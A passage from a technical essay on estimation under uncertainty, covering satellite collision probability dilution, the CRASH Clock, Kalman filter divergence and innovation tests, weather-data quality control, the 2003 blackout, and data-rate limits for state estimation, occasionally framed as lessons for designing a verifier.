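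Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, set out the usual calculation. The objects pass so quickly that analysts can ignore uncertainty along the direction of relative motion, which leaves a two-dimensional problem. If the combined position error is a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in both directions, and the estimated miss distance is d, the probability density at the point of collision is exp(−d²/2σ²)/(2πσ²). A collision corresponds to a circle with the combined radius r, whose area is πr². When r is much smaller than σ, multiplying the density by the area gives

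P ≈ (r²/2σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²).

With r = 10 m, d = 200 m and σ = 200 m, the probability is about 0.00076. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) gives NASA's threshold for a manoeuvre as 0.0001 and Starlink's as 0.00001, so this case would require a manoeuvre under either. Starlink has apparently lowered its threshold since then, to one in 30 million according to an article in Stuff (2026) by researchers from Thiele's team.

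Low thresholds lead to many manoeuvres. SpaceX reported 148,696 of them between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes across the fleet. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) puts the total at more than 355,000 over the previous year.

The default is the opposite of a gatekeeper's, because a satellite stays on course unless the calculation shows enough danger.

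### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one. SOCRATES, a free public screening service that T. S. Kelso runs using two-line elements, had predicted that they would miss by 584 metres. It had also listed closer approaches that week, none of which ended in a collision.

The public elements could easily be wrong by a kilometre, so a predicted miss of 584 metres could not rule out a collision. It also gave little reason to move. With r = 10 m and σ = 1 km, the formula gives a collision probability of about 0.00004, less than half of NASA's present threshold.

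Thiele and colleagues attribute the collision mainly to a lack of information about manoeuvre plans. That can be only part of the explanation, because Cosmos 2251 could not manoeuvre. Even with full details of Iridium's plans, the dead satellite's position would have been uncertain, probably by hundreds of metres.

### How worse data can lower the probability

Greater uncertainty can make a collision look less likely, an effect called *probability dilution*. In the next table, r is always 10 m and the threshold is NASA's 0.0001. The second column shows the calculated probability for an estimated miss distance of 200 m. The third shows it for an estimated miss distance of zero, which gives the highest probability the calculation could produce.

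| σ | Probability at d = 200 m | Highest possible probability | Head-on collisions that the threshold would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.000007 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| 200 m | 0.00076 | 0.00125 | 8% |
| 500 m | 0.00018 | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 1 km | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 100% |
| 2 km | 0.000012 | 0.0000125 | 100% |

At σ = 50 m, the data are good enough to show that the objects will probably miss. At 200 m, a collision is a realistic possibility. At 2 km, the bell curve is spread over such a large area that hardly any of it falls within a circle 10 metres in radius, so the probability drops well below the threshold. Poor tracking would then lead the operator to leave the satellite on its current orbit.

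The table also shows why covariance realism matters. If the true σ is 200 m but the analyst believes it is 50 m, the calculated probability is about a hundred times too low. If the analyst believes it is 2 km, the probability is about sixty times too low.

The last column follows from the formula. When two objects are going to collide head-on, the estimated miss distance is entirely error, and exp(−d²/2σ²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The calculated probability is this value multiplied by the highest possible probability. It therefore falls below the threshold in a fraction of cases equal to the threshold divided by the highest possible probability. At σ = 500 m, that is 0.0001/0.0002, or half. When σ exceeds about 710 m, even the highest possible probability is below the threshold, so no estimated miss distance can trigger a manoeuvre.

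Balch and colleagues made the same comparison for a NASA group that treats probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. The group would flag 91 per cent of head-on collisions when σ is ten times the combined radius and 65 per cent when it is twenty times. Above about 34 times, it would flag none. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, σ must therefore be below about 170 metres for the group to flag any head-on collisions. Errors in collision screening are usually hundreds of metres, and they can reach kilometres for predictions made more than a week ahead.

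The paper's *false confidence theorem* generalises the result. For nearly any continuous probability distribution that analysts infer from noisy data, some false statement will almost always receive a high probability. The proof takes a region around the true value so small that the distribution gives it almost no probability. The statement that the true value lies outside this region is false, yet it receives nearly all the probability. Few people care about tiny regions chosen after the fact, but operators screening for collisions do care about a region this small, because only a tiny range of relative positions would mean a collision.

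### Replies and remedies

A Bayesian can reply that 0.000012 is the right collision probability when the data are poor. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes that the standard calculation is equivalent to a Bayesian one that starts by treating every relative position as equally likely. That assumption is reasonable over a few kilometres for two objects on unrelated orbits. If it holds, about 12 in a million encounters with the same readings would end in a collision.

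Balch and colleagues instead ask how often the alarm would sound for a pair that is certain to collide. Both calculations can be correct. The Bayesian figure helps an operator decide which of many encounters to use its limited fuel on. But it is weak evidence that a particular encounter is safe, because with σ = 2 km an actual collision would also produce a probability of 0.0000125 or less.

Lowering the threshold helps somewhat. Starlink's 2024 threshold of 0.00001 raises the largest σ at which an alarm is possible for a 10-metre radius from 710 m to 2.2 km. But a lower threshold leads to more manoeuvres, and the share of real collisions the operator catches still depends on data quality. Balch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold can give a consistent detection rate.

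Some analysts instead use the *maximum probability*, the highest value that P can take for any σ. It equals r²/(e d²), where e is about 2.718, which gives 0.00092 for d = 200 m. Poor tracking can't lower this figure directly, but it can still make d wrong. If σ is 2 km and the objects are going to collide head-on, the estimated miss distance will usually be a couple of kilometres, and the maximum probability will exceed 0.0001 in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Balch and colleagues doubted this method but did not rule it out.

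One recommended test is to draw an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position and act whenever the two overlap. An ellipsoid extending four standard deviations should contain the object's true position 99.9 per cent of the time. If the operator always moves when the ellipsoids overlap, a pair on a collision course will go unnoticed at most 0.227 per cent of the time. Worse data make the ellipsoids larger, so the test becomes more cautious, as it should. The guarantee assumes that the errors are unbiased and follow a normal distribution with the stated covariance. These assumptions may fail when the forecast extends too far ahead.

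The drawback is a large number of alarms. If σ were 500 m in every direction for each object, the test would flag every pair that came within 4 km. Thiele and colleagues calculate that, without manoeuvres, some satellite would pass within 1 km of another object every 41 seconds. The rate grows with the square of the distance, so passes within 4 km would occur every 2.6 seconds. Operators could not manoeuvre to avoid all of these passes. Balch and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more data first, which shrinks the ellipsoids, and manoeuvring only if the ellipsoids still overlap when time runs short.

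Dilution could also affect a gatekeeper. If it approves actions whenever the calculated probability of harm is low, and harm occurs only in a small part of the uncertain range, a worse sensor will lead it to approve more actions. The gatekeeper can avoid this by requiring, as the ellipsoid test does, that an action be safe in every state within a confidence region.

### The storm of May 2024

Between 10 and 12 May 2024, solar eruptions caused the largest geomagnetic storm in more than 20 years. Parker and Linares studied its effect on low satellites and found that forecasts made even a day ahead had badly underestimated it. On an index that peaked at 400, the official forecasts of the initial rise were 100 to 300 too low. When the storm had mostly passed, the newest forecast was far too high. The forecasts relied heavily on assuming that conditions would stay much the same.

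In a simple model of the upper atmosphere, the air at 400 km became up to six times denser within 12 hours. *CosmicDancePro* (2026) reports increases of up to 20 times the baseline. The satellite KANOPUS-V 3 began to lose 180 metres of height a day instead of 38. A forecast that assumed the slower rate would have been wrong by about 10 km along the satellite's track after one day and 40 km after two. New public orbital elements for the satellite also appeared less often during its rapid descent, so users had fewer corrections when they needed more.

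Operators then added to the uncertainty by manoeuvring thousands of satellites at once to regain lost height. Before the storm, about 300 of nearly 10,000 active satellites appeared to be manoeuvring; afterwards, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit were. Most of these belonged to Starlink, whose satellites correct their orbits automatically. Parker and Linares counted a manoeuvre only when a satellite rose by more than 100 metres in three hours, so they probably missed smaller ones. *The Gannon Storm* (2026), a later study, also calls manoeuvring on this scale unprecedented.

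The satellites' combined orbit corrections invalidated the forecasts that everyone was using to avoid collisions. Screening had to start again from new orbits after the satellites had moved and the storm had passed. Parker and Linares conclude that identifying possible collisions was very difficult or impossible during the storm and for days afterwards. No two satellites collided, but that is little evidence of how well screening worked, because collisions are rare over a few days even without it.

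The storm made the drag forecast wrong for every low satellite at once and prompted thousands of unplanned actions within a short time. The loss of aircraft reports in 2020 also caused many errors at the same time.

### The CRASH Clock

Thiele and colleagues proposed the CRASH (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) Clock to measure how much low orbit depends on continual correction. It is the expected time until a potential collision between two tracked objects if all satellites stopped manoeuvring and lost control of their orientation.

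The calculation treats objects in a thin shell around the Earth like molecules in a gas. For satellites alone, the rate of potential collisions is

rate = ½ N² A v V,

where N is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, A the area within which a pass counts as a potential collision, v the typical relative speed and V the volume of the shell. The half prevents each pair from counting twice. In the crowded shell around 550 km, N is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, A is 300 square metres and v is 10 km per second. For a shell 30 km thick, this gives about 0.09 potential collisions a day, or one every 11 days. Adding the other shells and kinds of object gives 5.5 days for June 2025.

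The values in the second column below come from Thiele and colleagues and from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock*. The other columns are calculated on the assumption that potential collisions occur at random at a constant rate.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a potential collision within 24 hours | Time until the chance reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% | 40 hours |
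| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% | 80 minutes |
| 20 March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% | 43 minutes |
| 4 May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% | 36 minutes |

The first version of the paper, in December 2025, gave 2.8 days for June 2025. The researchers later revised their calculation, which raised the figure for that month to 5.5 days. The Outer Space Institute attributes the revision to feedback from other researchers. On the revised method, the clock fell by more than half, to 2.5 days in May 2026. Comparing that figure with the original 2.8 days would wrongly suggest almost no change.

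The result depends strongly on what counts as a potential collision. The main version counts two satellites passing within 10 metres of each other, because a large satellite tumbling out of control could hit another at that distance. Many such passes would still be misses. With a threshold of 4.8 metres between satellites, and half that between a satellite and debris, the June 2025 value rises to 23 days and the 2018 value to 701 days. Both versions show a roughly thirtyfold fall, which supports Rosengren's view that the trend matters more than the exact number.

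The clock applies to all of low orbit. The 17 per cent is the chance of a potential collision anywhere among the tracked objects, although Scientific American described it as the risk to the average satellite. With about 14,000 active satellites, the average risk to each would be at most about one in 40,000 a day. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) uses a modified version of the clock and also treats it as a waiting time for the whole population at the current rate.

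The clock's figure of 2.5 days applies only if the corrections stop, and even then the first collision could come within hours or take weeks. It doesn't mean that a collision is due this week, because operators do manoeuvre, and they kept doing so even during the storm of May 2024. The clock also doesn't predict a runaway chain of collisions, which would take decades or centuries to develop. The researchers checked the method by simulating actual orbits, and the rate of close approaches was within a factor of two of the formula's. In one run, a satellite and a piece of debris passed within 30 metres of each other in the first three hours.

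## How an estimator goes wrong without noticing

Filter divergence is gradual, unlike the sudden damage that a geomagnetic storm or an unannounced manoeuvre does to an orbit forecast. The estimate drifts away from the true state while good readings keep arriving, and a verifier that relied on the filter's calculated error would have no warning.

### A constant that drifts

Suppose a gauge reads the pressure in a sealed tank once a minute, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The tank is slowly warming, so the pressure rises by 0.1 unit between readings and reaches 10 units at the hundredth. An engineer assumes that the pressure is constant and sets the model noise Q to zero.

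With Q = 0 and no earlier estimate, each reading adds one unit of information, so after n readings the variance P⁺ and the gain are both 1/n. The estimate is the average of all the readings. After 100 readings that average is about 5, while the pressure is 10. The filter computes a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.1, but its actual error is about 5, or 50 times as large.

The next reading will be about 5 units above the forecast, which is strong evidence of a mistake. But the gain is now 1/101, so the estimate rises by only 0.05 while the pressure rises by another 0.1. That increase in the estimate stays the same at every step, however wide the gap becomes. After 400 readings, the estimate is 20 units too low, with a reported error of 0.05.

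An unstable system gives the filter some protection against ignoring new readings. If errors double at every step, as in the earlier Kalman example, the forecast variance grows between readings, and the gain settles at 0.75 even with Q = 0. Quantities that the model treats as constant, including most parameters, don't have this protection.

Schlee, Standish and Toda (1967) described the problem in *Divergence in the Kalman Filter*. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, allowed for mistakes in the model and the noise variances, and derived a step-by-step formula for the actual error covariance. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compared actual with calculated variances for filters with wrong noise settings. Engineers can use such calculations to test a design against mistakes they have thought of. But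 Price's formula needs the true model as an input, so it can't reveal an unknown mistake in a running filter.

### Other ways to understate the error

Wrong estimates of the reading noise have a similar effect. If the pressure were constant but the engineer assumed a reading variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the filter would report half its actual error. In a particle filter, the same mistake can eliminate the best particles. *Particle Filters*, a tutorial, explains that realistic readings then look almost impossible, so resampling removes the particles that agree with the truth. Another problem the tutorial lists is a model that leaves out some of the changes the real system can make, because no particle will ever follow them.

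Small ensembles understate the forecast error through sampling, as described earlier, and the filter then gives too little weight to new observations.

A biased gauge causes a different kind of error. If the gauge always reads 2 units high, the average settles 2 units above the truth while the reported error shrinks towards zero. The readings still agree with the forecast, because both are 2 units too high.

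### When an ensemble filter blows up

Some ensemble filters fail much more severely, with estimates that grow until they exceed the largest number the computer can store, even though the true state stays within its normal range. *Catastrophic filter divergence in filtering nonlinear dissipative systems* (2010) distinguishes this failure from ordinary divergence. Kelly (2015), in *Data assimilation*, gives an example from the Lorenz 96 toy atmosphere, where the filter observes every fifth one of the 40 variables.

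Gottwald and Majda (2013) describe how this can happen when a correction moves an ensemble member to a state that the real system would never reach. The model then pulls the member back so strongly that the numerical calculation becomes unstable. Bad numerical methods are only part of the explanation. Kelly, Majda and Tong (2015), in *Concrete ensemble Kalman filters with rigorous catastrophic filter divergence*, proved that the failure occurs in a simple two-variable model. The correction step itself plays a crucial part, because it can magnify a small error in an observed variable and pass it on to an unobserved one. *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters* (2015) notes that ensembles are stable in numerical tests when every variable is observed, and that the failures appear when observations are sparse.

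Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015) proposed a remedy in *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation*. Their filter adds variance only when the innovations, or the covariances between observed and unobserved variables, exceed a limit. They proved that this keeps the estimates bounded, then ran 100 trials on Lorenz 96 at each of three turbulence strengths. The last column gives the typical error under strong turbulence, where a naive estimate based on long-run averages has an error of 12.9.

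| Inflation | Blow-ups, weak turbulence | Moderate | Strong | Error, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12% | 100% | – |
| Constant | 0% | 0% | 18% | – |
| Adaptive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24.5 |
| Constant and adaptive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.9 |

Adaptive inflation alone prevented every blow-up, but under strong turbulence its error was almost twice that of the naive estimate. This could leave a verifier worse off, since a blow-up is easier to notice than an inaccurate estimate. With both kinds of inflation and better tuning, the error fell to 8.5.

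Observing more often can make an estimate less accurate. When Tong and colleagues shortened the observation interval from 0.1 to 0.01 time units, the error of the combined filter rose from 6.4 to 25.8. They suggest that very short intervals violate the conditions for observability. The result comes from a toy system with a numerical method chosen to need little computation, so it may not apply to a well-designed filter for a real system.

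### The innovation test

The standard way to look for divergence is to check whether innovations are as large as the filter predicts. The predicted covariance of the innovation is

S = H P Hᵀ + R,

which combines the forecast error with the reading error. The test calculates

d² = (y − H x_f)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − H x_f).

If the filter's covariances are right and its errors average zero, d² averages m, the number of observed quantities. A much higher average means the errors are larger than the covariances imply, and a much lower one means they are smaller. For the oil tank, the stick reading was 30 litres below the forecast and S was 600, so d² was 900/600, or 1.5, which is unremarkable for one quantity.

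At the fortieth pressure reading, the filter uses a variance of 1/39 for its forecast and 1 for the gauge, so S is 1.026. If the reading is 2 units above the forecast, which is the average gap by then, d² is 3.9. With a correct filter and Gaussian errors, d² would exceed 3.84 in 5 per cent of readings, so this result is only mildly suspicious. Yet the estimate is already wrong by about twelve times its reported error. The test misses this because it compares the gap mainly with the gauge's noise, which is much larger than the reported error.

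Adding up d² over ten readings makes a steady drift easier to detect. The total should average 10, but for readings 31 to 40 it averages about 41. The engineer still has to choose a threshold, and a higher one means fewer false alarms but more missed drifts.

| False alarms per test | Chance of missing the drift, reading 40 alone | Chance of missing it, readings 31–40 together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 1% |
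| 1% | 73% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 17% |

If every alarm halted an AI system, then at one reading a minute, a single-reading test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would stop the system about 14 times a day. A ten-reading test with a rate of 0.1 per cent would stop it about once a week. But pooling readings can hide a brief fault. A single reading 4 standard deviations out will usually trigger the single-reading test, even at the strictest threshold in the table, but the pooled test will usually miss it. An engineer would probably want to run both tests.

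The test cannot detect an error, at any threshold, if a different state would produce the same readings under the measurement model. For example, it cannot distinguish a constant gauge bias from a higher pressure.

### When the forecast is wrong and the reading is right

Weather services use almost the same test to screen individual readings. According to ESA's *Intro to quality control and bias correction of observations*, they reject a reading if its squared innovation is too large compared with the sum of the forecast and reading variances. This rule rejects the reading even when the innovation is large because the forecast is wrong.

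In the pressure example, a rule that discarded readings more than five standard deviations from the forecast would begin rejecting most of them soon after the hundredth. The estimate would then stop moving, and the gap would widen by the full 0.1 at every step.

This happened when the storm Martin reached the French coast on 27 December 1999. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, examined how ERA-Interim, an ECMWF reconstruction of past weather, had handled it. The system normally rejected surface pressure readings that differed from the forecast by more than about 4 hPa. The forecast storm was too weak and in the wrong place, so the system rejected most of the readings near the storm's centre, although a hand analysis showed that all the French readings were correct. The lowest was 963.5 hPa. According to Holm (2014), in *Quality control*,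 ERA-Interim's analysis gave 977 hPa at that station, 13.5 hPa too high. ECMWF's operational analysis at the time was similarly poor.

Rejections like these can also harm forecasts for places far away. In June 2008, ECMWF's system discarded balloon and aircraft readings from high above North America, most of them only just outside the limits. Its five-day forecasts for Europe were then exceptionally poor. When Tavolato and Isaksen reran the forecast with the readings included, the forecast improved greatly.

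ECMWF had assumed that extreme readings were mostly gross errors with no useful information. Eighteen months of innovations showed otherwise, once known faulty stations had gone from the data. In September 2009 the centre therefore began using a *Huber norm* for many conventional observations, which reduces the weight of a distant reading gradually. If x is the innovation in standard deviations and c is the point at which the reduction starts, the weight beyond c is

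(2c|x| − c²)/x².

With c = 1, a reading 8 standard deviations from the forecast still gets 23 per cent of its normal weight. When Tavolato and Isaksen reran the December storm with this method, every pressure reading got at least 16 per cent of its normal weight, and the estimated centre of the storm moved west to the position indicated by the readings.

Over a three-month test, the average benefit was small in the northern hemisphere and zero in the southern. That is unsurprising, because the old limits had rejected only about 0.6 per cent of pressure readings from land stations.

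### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for an overconfident filter is to increase Q, which keeps the gain from falling to zero. The next table shows the effect on the pressure estimate after 100 readings.

| Q | Gain | Typical actual error | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

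At Q = 0.1 the reported error is about right. At Q = 1 the estimate follows the gauge's noise too closely and gets worse. If the original model were correct and the pressure really were constant, the extra noise at Q = 0.1 would raise the filter's error from 0.1 to about 0.4. Inflating an ensemble involves the same tradeoff. Adaptive inflation, which *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers* applies to epidemics, depends on innovations, so it misses the same errors as the innovation test.

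Estimating the missing parameter deals with the cause more directly. If the filter treats the rate of pressure change as a second unknown, 100 readings determine the rate to within about 0.0035 per step and the current pressure to within 0.2. The filter no longer diverges, although its reported error is twice as large as before. Influenza forecasters also use this approach. *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast* describes filters that use only estimates of new cases to correct both the number of susceptible people and parameters such as the average infectious period.

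But the estimator now assumes that the rate is constant too. If the tank stopped warming after the hundredth reading, by the two-hundredth the estimate would be about 2.5 units too high, with a reported error of 0.14. Adding noise to the rate in the model would prevent this but make the estimate less certain. Extra parameters can also absorb errors that have other causes, as the householder's burn rate absorbed the leak.

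Bias correction, described earlier for satellite readings, can settle on the wrong value. This happened with a weather station in Antarctica whose pressure readings were off by a nearly constant 18 hPa, probably because its recorded altitude was wrong. ECMWF's old limits had rejected almost all of these readings. In a test of the Huber method covering the same December as the French storm, a few passed the looser limits. Each had little weight, but all had the same error, and within a few cycles they had pulled the forecast about 8 hPa towards them.

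The automatic bias correction then started. It had left the station uncorrected until the gap narrowed, because the developers had forgotten to raise its own limit of 15 hPa. It now subtracted the remaining 9 hPa, so the innovations fell to almost nothing while the analysis stayed about 9 hPa wrong. Tavolato and Isaksen noticed only because they had a control analysis for comparison. With the limit raised to 25 hPa, the scheme removed 17 hPa of the bias and the problem disappeared.

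A control analysis is rarely available outside a test, so an independent reference instrument is a more general protection. If the tank gets a second, unbiased gauge with the same random error, the average difference over ten pairs of readings will reveal the 2-unit bias at about 4.5 standard deviations. The difference doesn't show which gauge is wrong, so someone still has to calibrate them or add a third. Reference instruments also cost money to install and maintain, and they help only in the places that have them.

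### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Operators of large power grids run a check similar to a verifier's. A state estimator combines measurements with a model of the network to estimate the voltages and power flows. *Contingency analysis* then starts from that estimate, simulates the loss of one line or generator at a time, and lists the overloads that would result.

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout began in Ohio and spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lived in the affected area, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose regional coordinator was the Midwest ISO (MISO). In its interim findings, the task force said that MISO's state estimator could not assess conditions for most of the time between 12:37 and 15:34. *Systems Failure Anatomy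 of a Blackout*, an engineering course text from EZ-pdh, gives a longer period, from 12:15 to 16:04, ending when the estimator returned to full automatic operation.

MISO's estimator first failed because its model showed a line in service that was actually out, so the calculated flows did not match the measured ones. An analyst switched off the automatic runs while he corrected the model, then forgot to switch them back on. Before anyone noticed, another line, Stuart-Atlanta, touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. This line was outside MISO's area and its status did not feed automatically into MISO's model, so the estimator failed again. The mismatch showed that the model was wrong, but not which line was responsible. MISO got confirmation that Stuart-Atlanta was out only when it called PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, between 15:31 and 15:33.

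Without a valid state, contingency analysis could not give a reliable warning. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, records that the tool listed several hundred violations at around 15:00, but with the estimator out of action, that list is very unlikely to have been reliable. FirstEnergy lost a major line at 15:05, and the investigators' simulations show that from then on a correct analysis would have found that a further loss would cause violations. At 15:36 MISO called FirstEnergy to warn that losing the Hanna-Juniper line would cause an overload, but the line had already failed four minutes earlier.

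FirstEnergy's operators were also relying on outdated information. Their alarm software had stalled, and no new alarms arrived after 14:14. They did not begin to suspect the fault for more than 90 minutes, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw all the expected processes running, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked. Meanwhile, a neighbouring utility reported that a line it shared with FirstEnergy had briefly tripped. The report was correct, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed it as inaccurate or irrelevant because his own screens showed nothing wrong.

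A working estimator could not have prevented the first line failures, because overgrown trees caused them. The three FirstEnergy lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 were all carrying less power than their ratings allowed. The estimator could have given MISO up to an hour's warning that the grid could no longer withstand another loss, but the warning would have helped only if FirstEnergy's operators had believed it.

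## How often the world must be observed

Even with the right model and noise settings, a filter needs to get enough information from its instruments in time. Control theorists have proved minimum requirements for both the amount of information and its timing. The proofs cover idealised systems, but in those systems the requirements apply to every estimator, however much computing power it has.

### The data-rate theorem

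The *data-rate theorem* gives the smallest number of bits per step that lets an estimator keep up with an unstable system. For one variable, it follows from counting. Suppose the estimator knows only that x lies in an interval of width W, and the model multiplies x by a at each step, where |a| is greater than 1. After one step the interval is |a|W wide. A sensor that sees x exactly then sends r bits. These can pick out one of 2^r equal parts of the interval, which leaves a width of |a|W/2^r. The interval becomes narrower than it was before the step only if 2^r exceeds |a|, or

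r > log₂|a|.

No code can guarantee that r bits will narrow an interval of uncertainty to less than 1/2^r of its length, because r bits distinguish only 2^r cases and at least one case must cover that fraction or more. If errors double at every step, one bit per step can keep the uncertainty constant but can't reduce it.

Disturbances raise the requirement. If they widen the interval by D at each step, its width just before a message settles at

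D/(1 − |a|/2^r).

With a = 2, two bits per step hold the interval's width before each message at 2D, and three bits hold it at 1.33D. With one bit, the interval widens by D at every step. Because a message can't contain information about a disturbance that hasn't happened yet, bringing the width before a message below D requires a shorter step, however many bits are sent.

With several variables, each *eigenvalue* λ of the model matrix M is the factor by which the model multiplies the state along one particular direction. The theorem adds up the directions in which errors grow:

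r > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, over all i with |λᵢ| > 1.

If the factors are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the minimum is 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. The third direction adds nothing because errors in it shrink by themselves.

The best-known proofs are by Tatikonda and Mitter (2004) and by Nair and Evans (2004). *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (Park and Sahai, 2013) reports that the earliest work assumed bounded disturbances and that Nair extended the result to Gaussian ones. *On optimal coding of non-linear dynamical systems* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2017) describes the condition as necessary and almost sufficient.

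The theorem constrains the rate of information, not the frequency of messages. One bit per step and five bits every fifth step both satisfy it, but with five-step gaps the uncertainty interval grows 32-fold between messages. A verifier therefore needs readings often enough to keep the interval within its tolerance, and each reading must carry enough information to meet the rate the theorem requires.

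In theory, tracking a weather pattern whose error doubles daily takes only a little more than one bit of data a day. ECMWF uses millions of readings, partly because the atmosphere has a great many growing patterns of error and partly because real instruments convey information less efficiently than the sensor assumed in the proof. That sensor measures the state exactly and has access to the estimator's current estimate, so it never sends a redundant bit.

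Delay also matters. Park and Sahai point out that a noisy channel with enough capacity in the usual sense can still be inadequate, because errors keep growing while the estimator waits for a reliable message.

### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system the growth factor changes from place to place, so there is no fixed list of eigenvalues to add up. *Topological entropy* replaces the sum. Let N(n, ε) be the largest number of starting states whose paths over n steps are distinguishable at a resolution of ε. The entropy is the growth rate of this number,

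h = lim (1/n) log₂ N(n, ε),

as n becomes very large and ε then becomes very small. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it at each step and keep only the fractional part. In binary, each step deletes the leading digit and moves all the others up one place. The number of distinguishable paths doubles with each step, so the entropy is one bit per step.

The required rate also depends on what the estimator has to achieve.

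| Measure | What an estimator can achieve above this rate |
|---|---|
| Metric entropy | A small error on average |
| Topological entropy | An error that always stays below a chosen limit, given a sufficiently accurate start |
| Estimation entropy | An error that shrinks exponentially at a chosen rate |
| Restoration entropy | An error that never exceeds a fixed multiple of the initial error |

Kawan and Yüksel showed that the first goal can require a lower data rate than the second, so a data link that is fast enough for good average forecasts may be too slow for a safety check.

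Estimation entropy, which Liberzon and Mitra introduced, equals topological entropy when the chosen rate at which the error shrinks is zero, as Kawan (2016) explains in *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents*. Making the error shrink faster requires more bits, even in a stable system. In the unheated house, the temperature error halves every ten hours without readings. To make it halve every five hours, the estimator needs one bit every ten hours.

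*Restoration entropy*, introduced by Matveev and Pogromsky, uses a stricter test. The possible states initially fill a small ball of radius δ. Running the model forward for a time t stretches the ball, and the estimator needs enough bits to identify which of several new balls of radius δ contains the true state. The entropy is the number of bits per unit of time for the worst starting point, in the limit of small δ and long t.

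For the three-equation system from Lorenz's 1963 paper, with the usual parameters, Hafstein and Kawan (2018) quote an upper bound of 17.06 bits per unit of time on the data rate needed to estimate the state (*Numerical approximation of the data-rate limit for state estimation under communication constraints*). Errors near the system's equilibrium at zero grow at a rate of 11.83, and 11.83/ln 2 is also 17.06, so the bound is exact for any region that surrounds that point. On a typical path the long-run growth rate is only about 0.9, which corresponds to 1.3 bits. Paths seldom pass close to the equilibrium, but a communication link sized for the average rate would fall far behind when one did.

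### Why robust estimation needs a higher rate

Restoration entropy is never smaller than topological entropy. *On the relation between topological entropy and restoration entropy* (Kawan, 2018) examines when the two are equal for Anosov systems, which are chaotic systems in which every state has some directions that stretch and others that shrink. The two are equal only if the total stretching rate has the same long-run average on every repeating path. This equality is fragile because a small change to the rules near one such path can alter its average while leaving most of the others unchanged.

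His example is Arnold's cat map, which turns (x, y) into (2x + y, x + y) and keeps the fractional parts. It stretches errors by a factor of 2.618 everywhere, so the topological and restoration entropies are both log₂ 2.618, or 1.39 bits per step. Adding 0.01 sin(2πx) to the first coordinate leaves the topological entropy at 1.39 but raises the stretching factor at (0, 0) to 2.664, so the restoration entropy is at least 1.41.

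That difference is small. A stronger reason to use the higher rate is that a verifier's model will always contain small errors. Topological entropy can jump when the model changes slightly, so a link designed around it might be too slow for the real system. Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky (2020) proved in *Remote state estimation problem* that an upper bound on restoration entropy remains valid under small model errors with only a small correction.

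They also made the bound easier to calculate. An engineer chooses a way of measuring distance, which can vary from state to state, and finds the greatest stretching in a single step. Any choice gives a valid upper bound, and a good choice brings it as close to the true value as desired. *A subgradient algorithm for data-rate optimization in the remote state estimation problem* (2021) gives an algorithm that searches for a good choice.

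### Readings at regular intervals

Real sensors send noisy readings instead of perfectly chosen bits, so the interval between readings needs a separate calculation. In the earlier Kalman example, where errors double at every step and Q = R = 1, a reading at every step held the forecast variance at 4.24. With a reading at every fifth step, the variance after a correction, P⁺, grows to 1,024P⁺ + 341 before the next one. Since P⁺ = P/(P + 1), the steady state satisfies

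P² − 1,364P − 341 = 0,

and P is about 1,364. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Interval between readings | Forecast variance before a reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4.24 | 2.1 |
| 2 steps | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 steps | 84.2 | 9.2 |
| 4 steps | 340 | 18 |
| 5 steps | 1,364 | 37 |
| 10 steps | 1.4 million | 1,180 |

The variance stays bounded however long the interval between readings, but each extra step between readings roughly doubles the standard deviation. A verifier that can tolerate a standard deviation of at most 10 needs a reading at least every third step. Improving the sensor is a poor substitute for reading it more often. With a perfect sensor read every fifth step, the variance is 341, almost exactly the same as with an ordinary sensor read every fourth step.

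### Readings that arrive at random

Networks lose messages, and clouds or obstacles can block a sensor's view. Suppose each reading arrives with probability p, independently of the others. In 2004 Sinopoli and colleagues proved that there is a critical probability, at or below which the expected error variance can grow without limit. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, later calculated it for a wide class of linear systems as

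p_c = 1 − 1/|λ|²,

where λ is the eigenvalue of largest size. For a = 2 that is 0.75.

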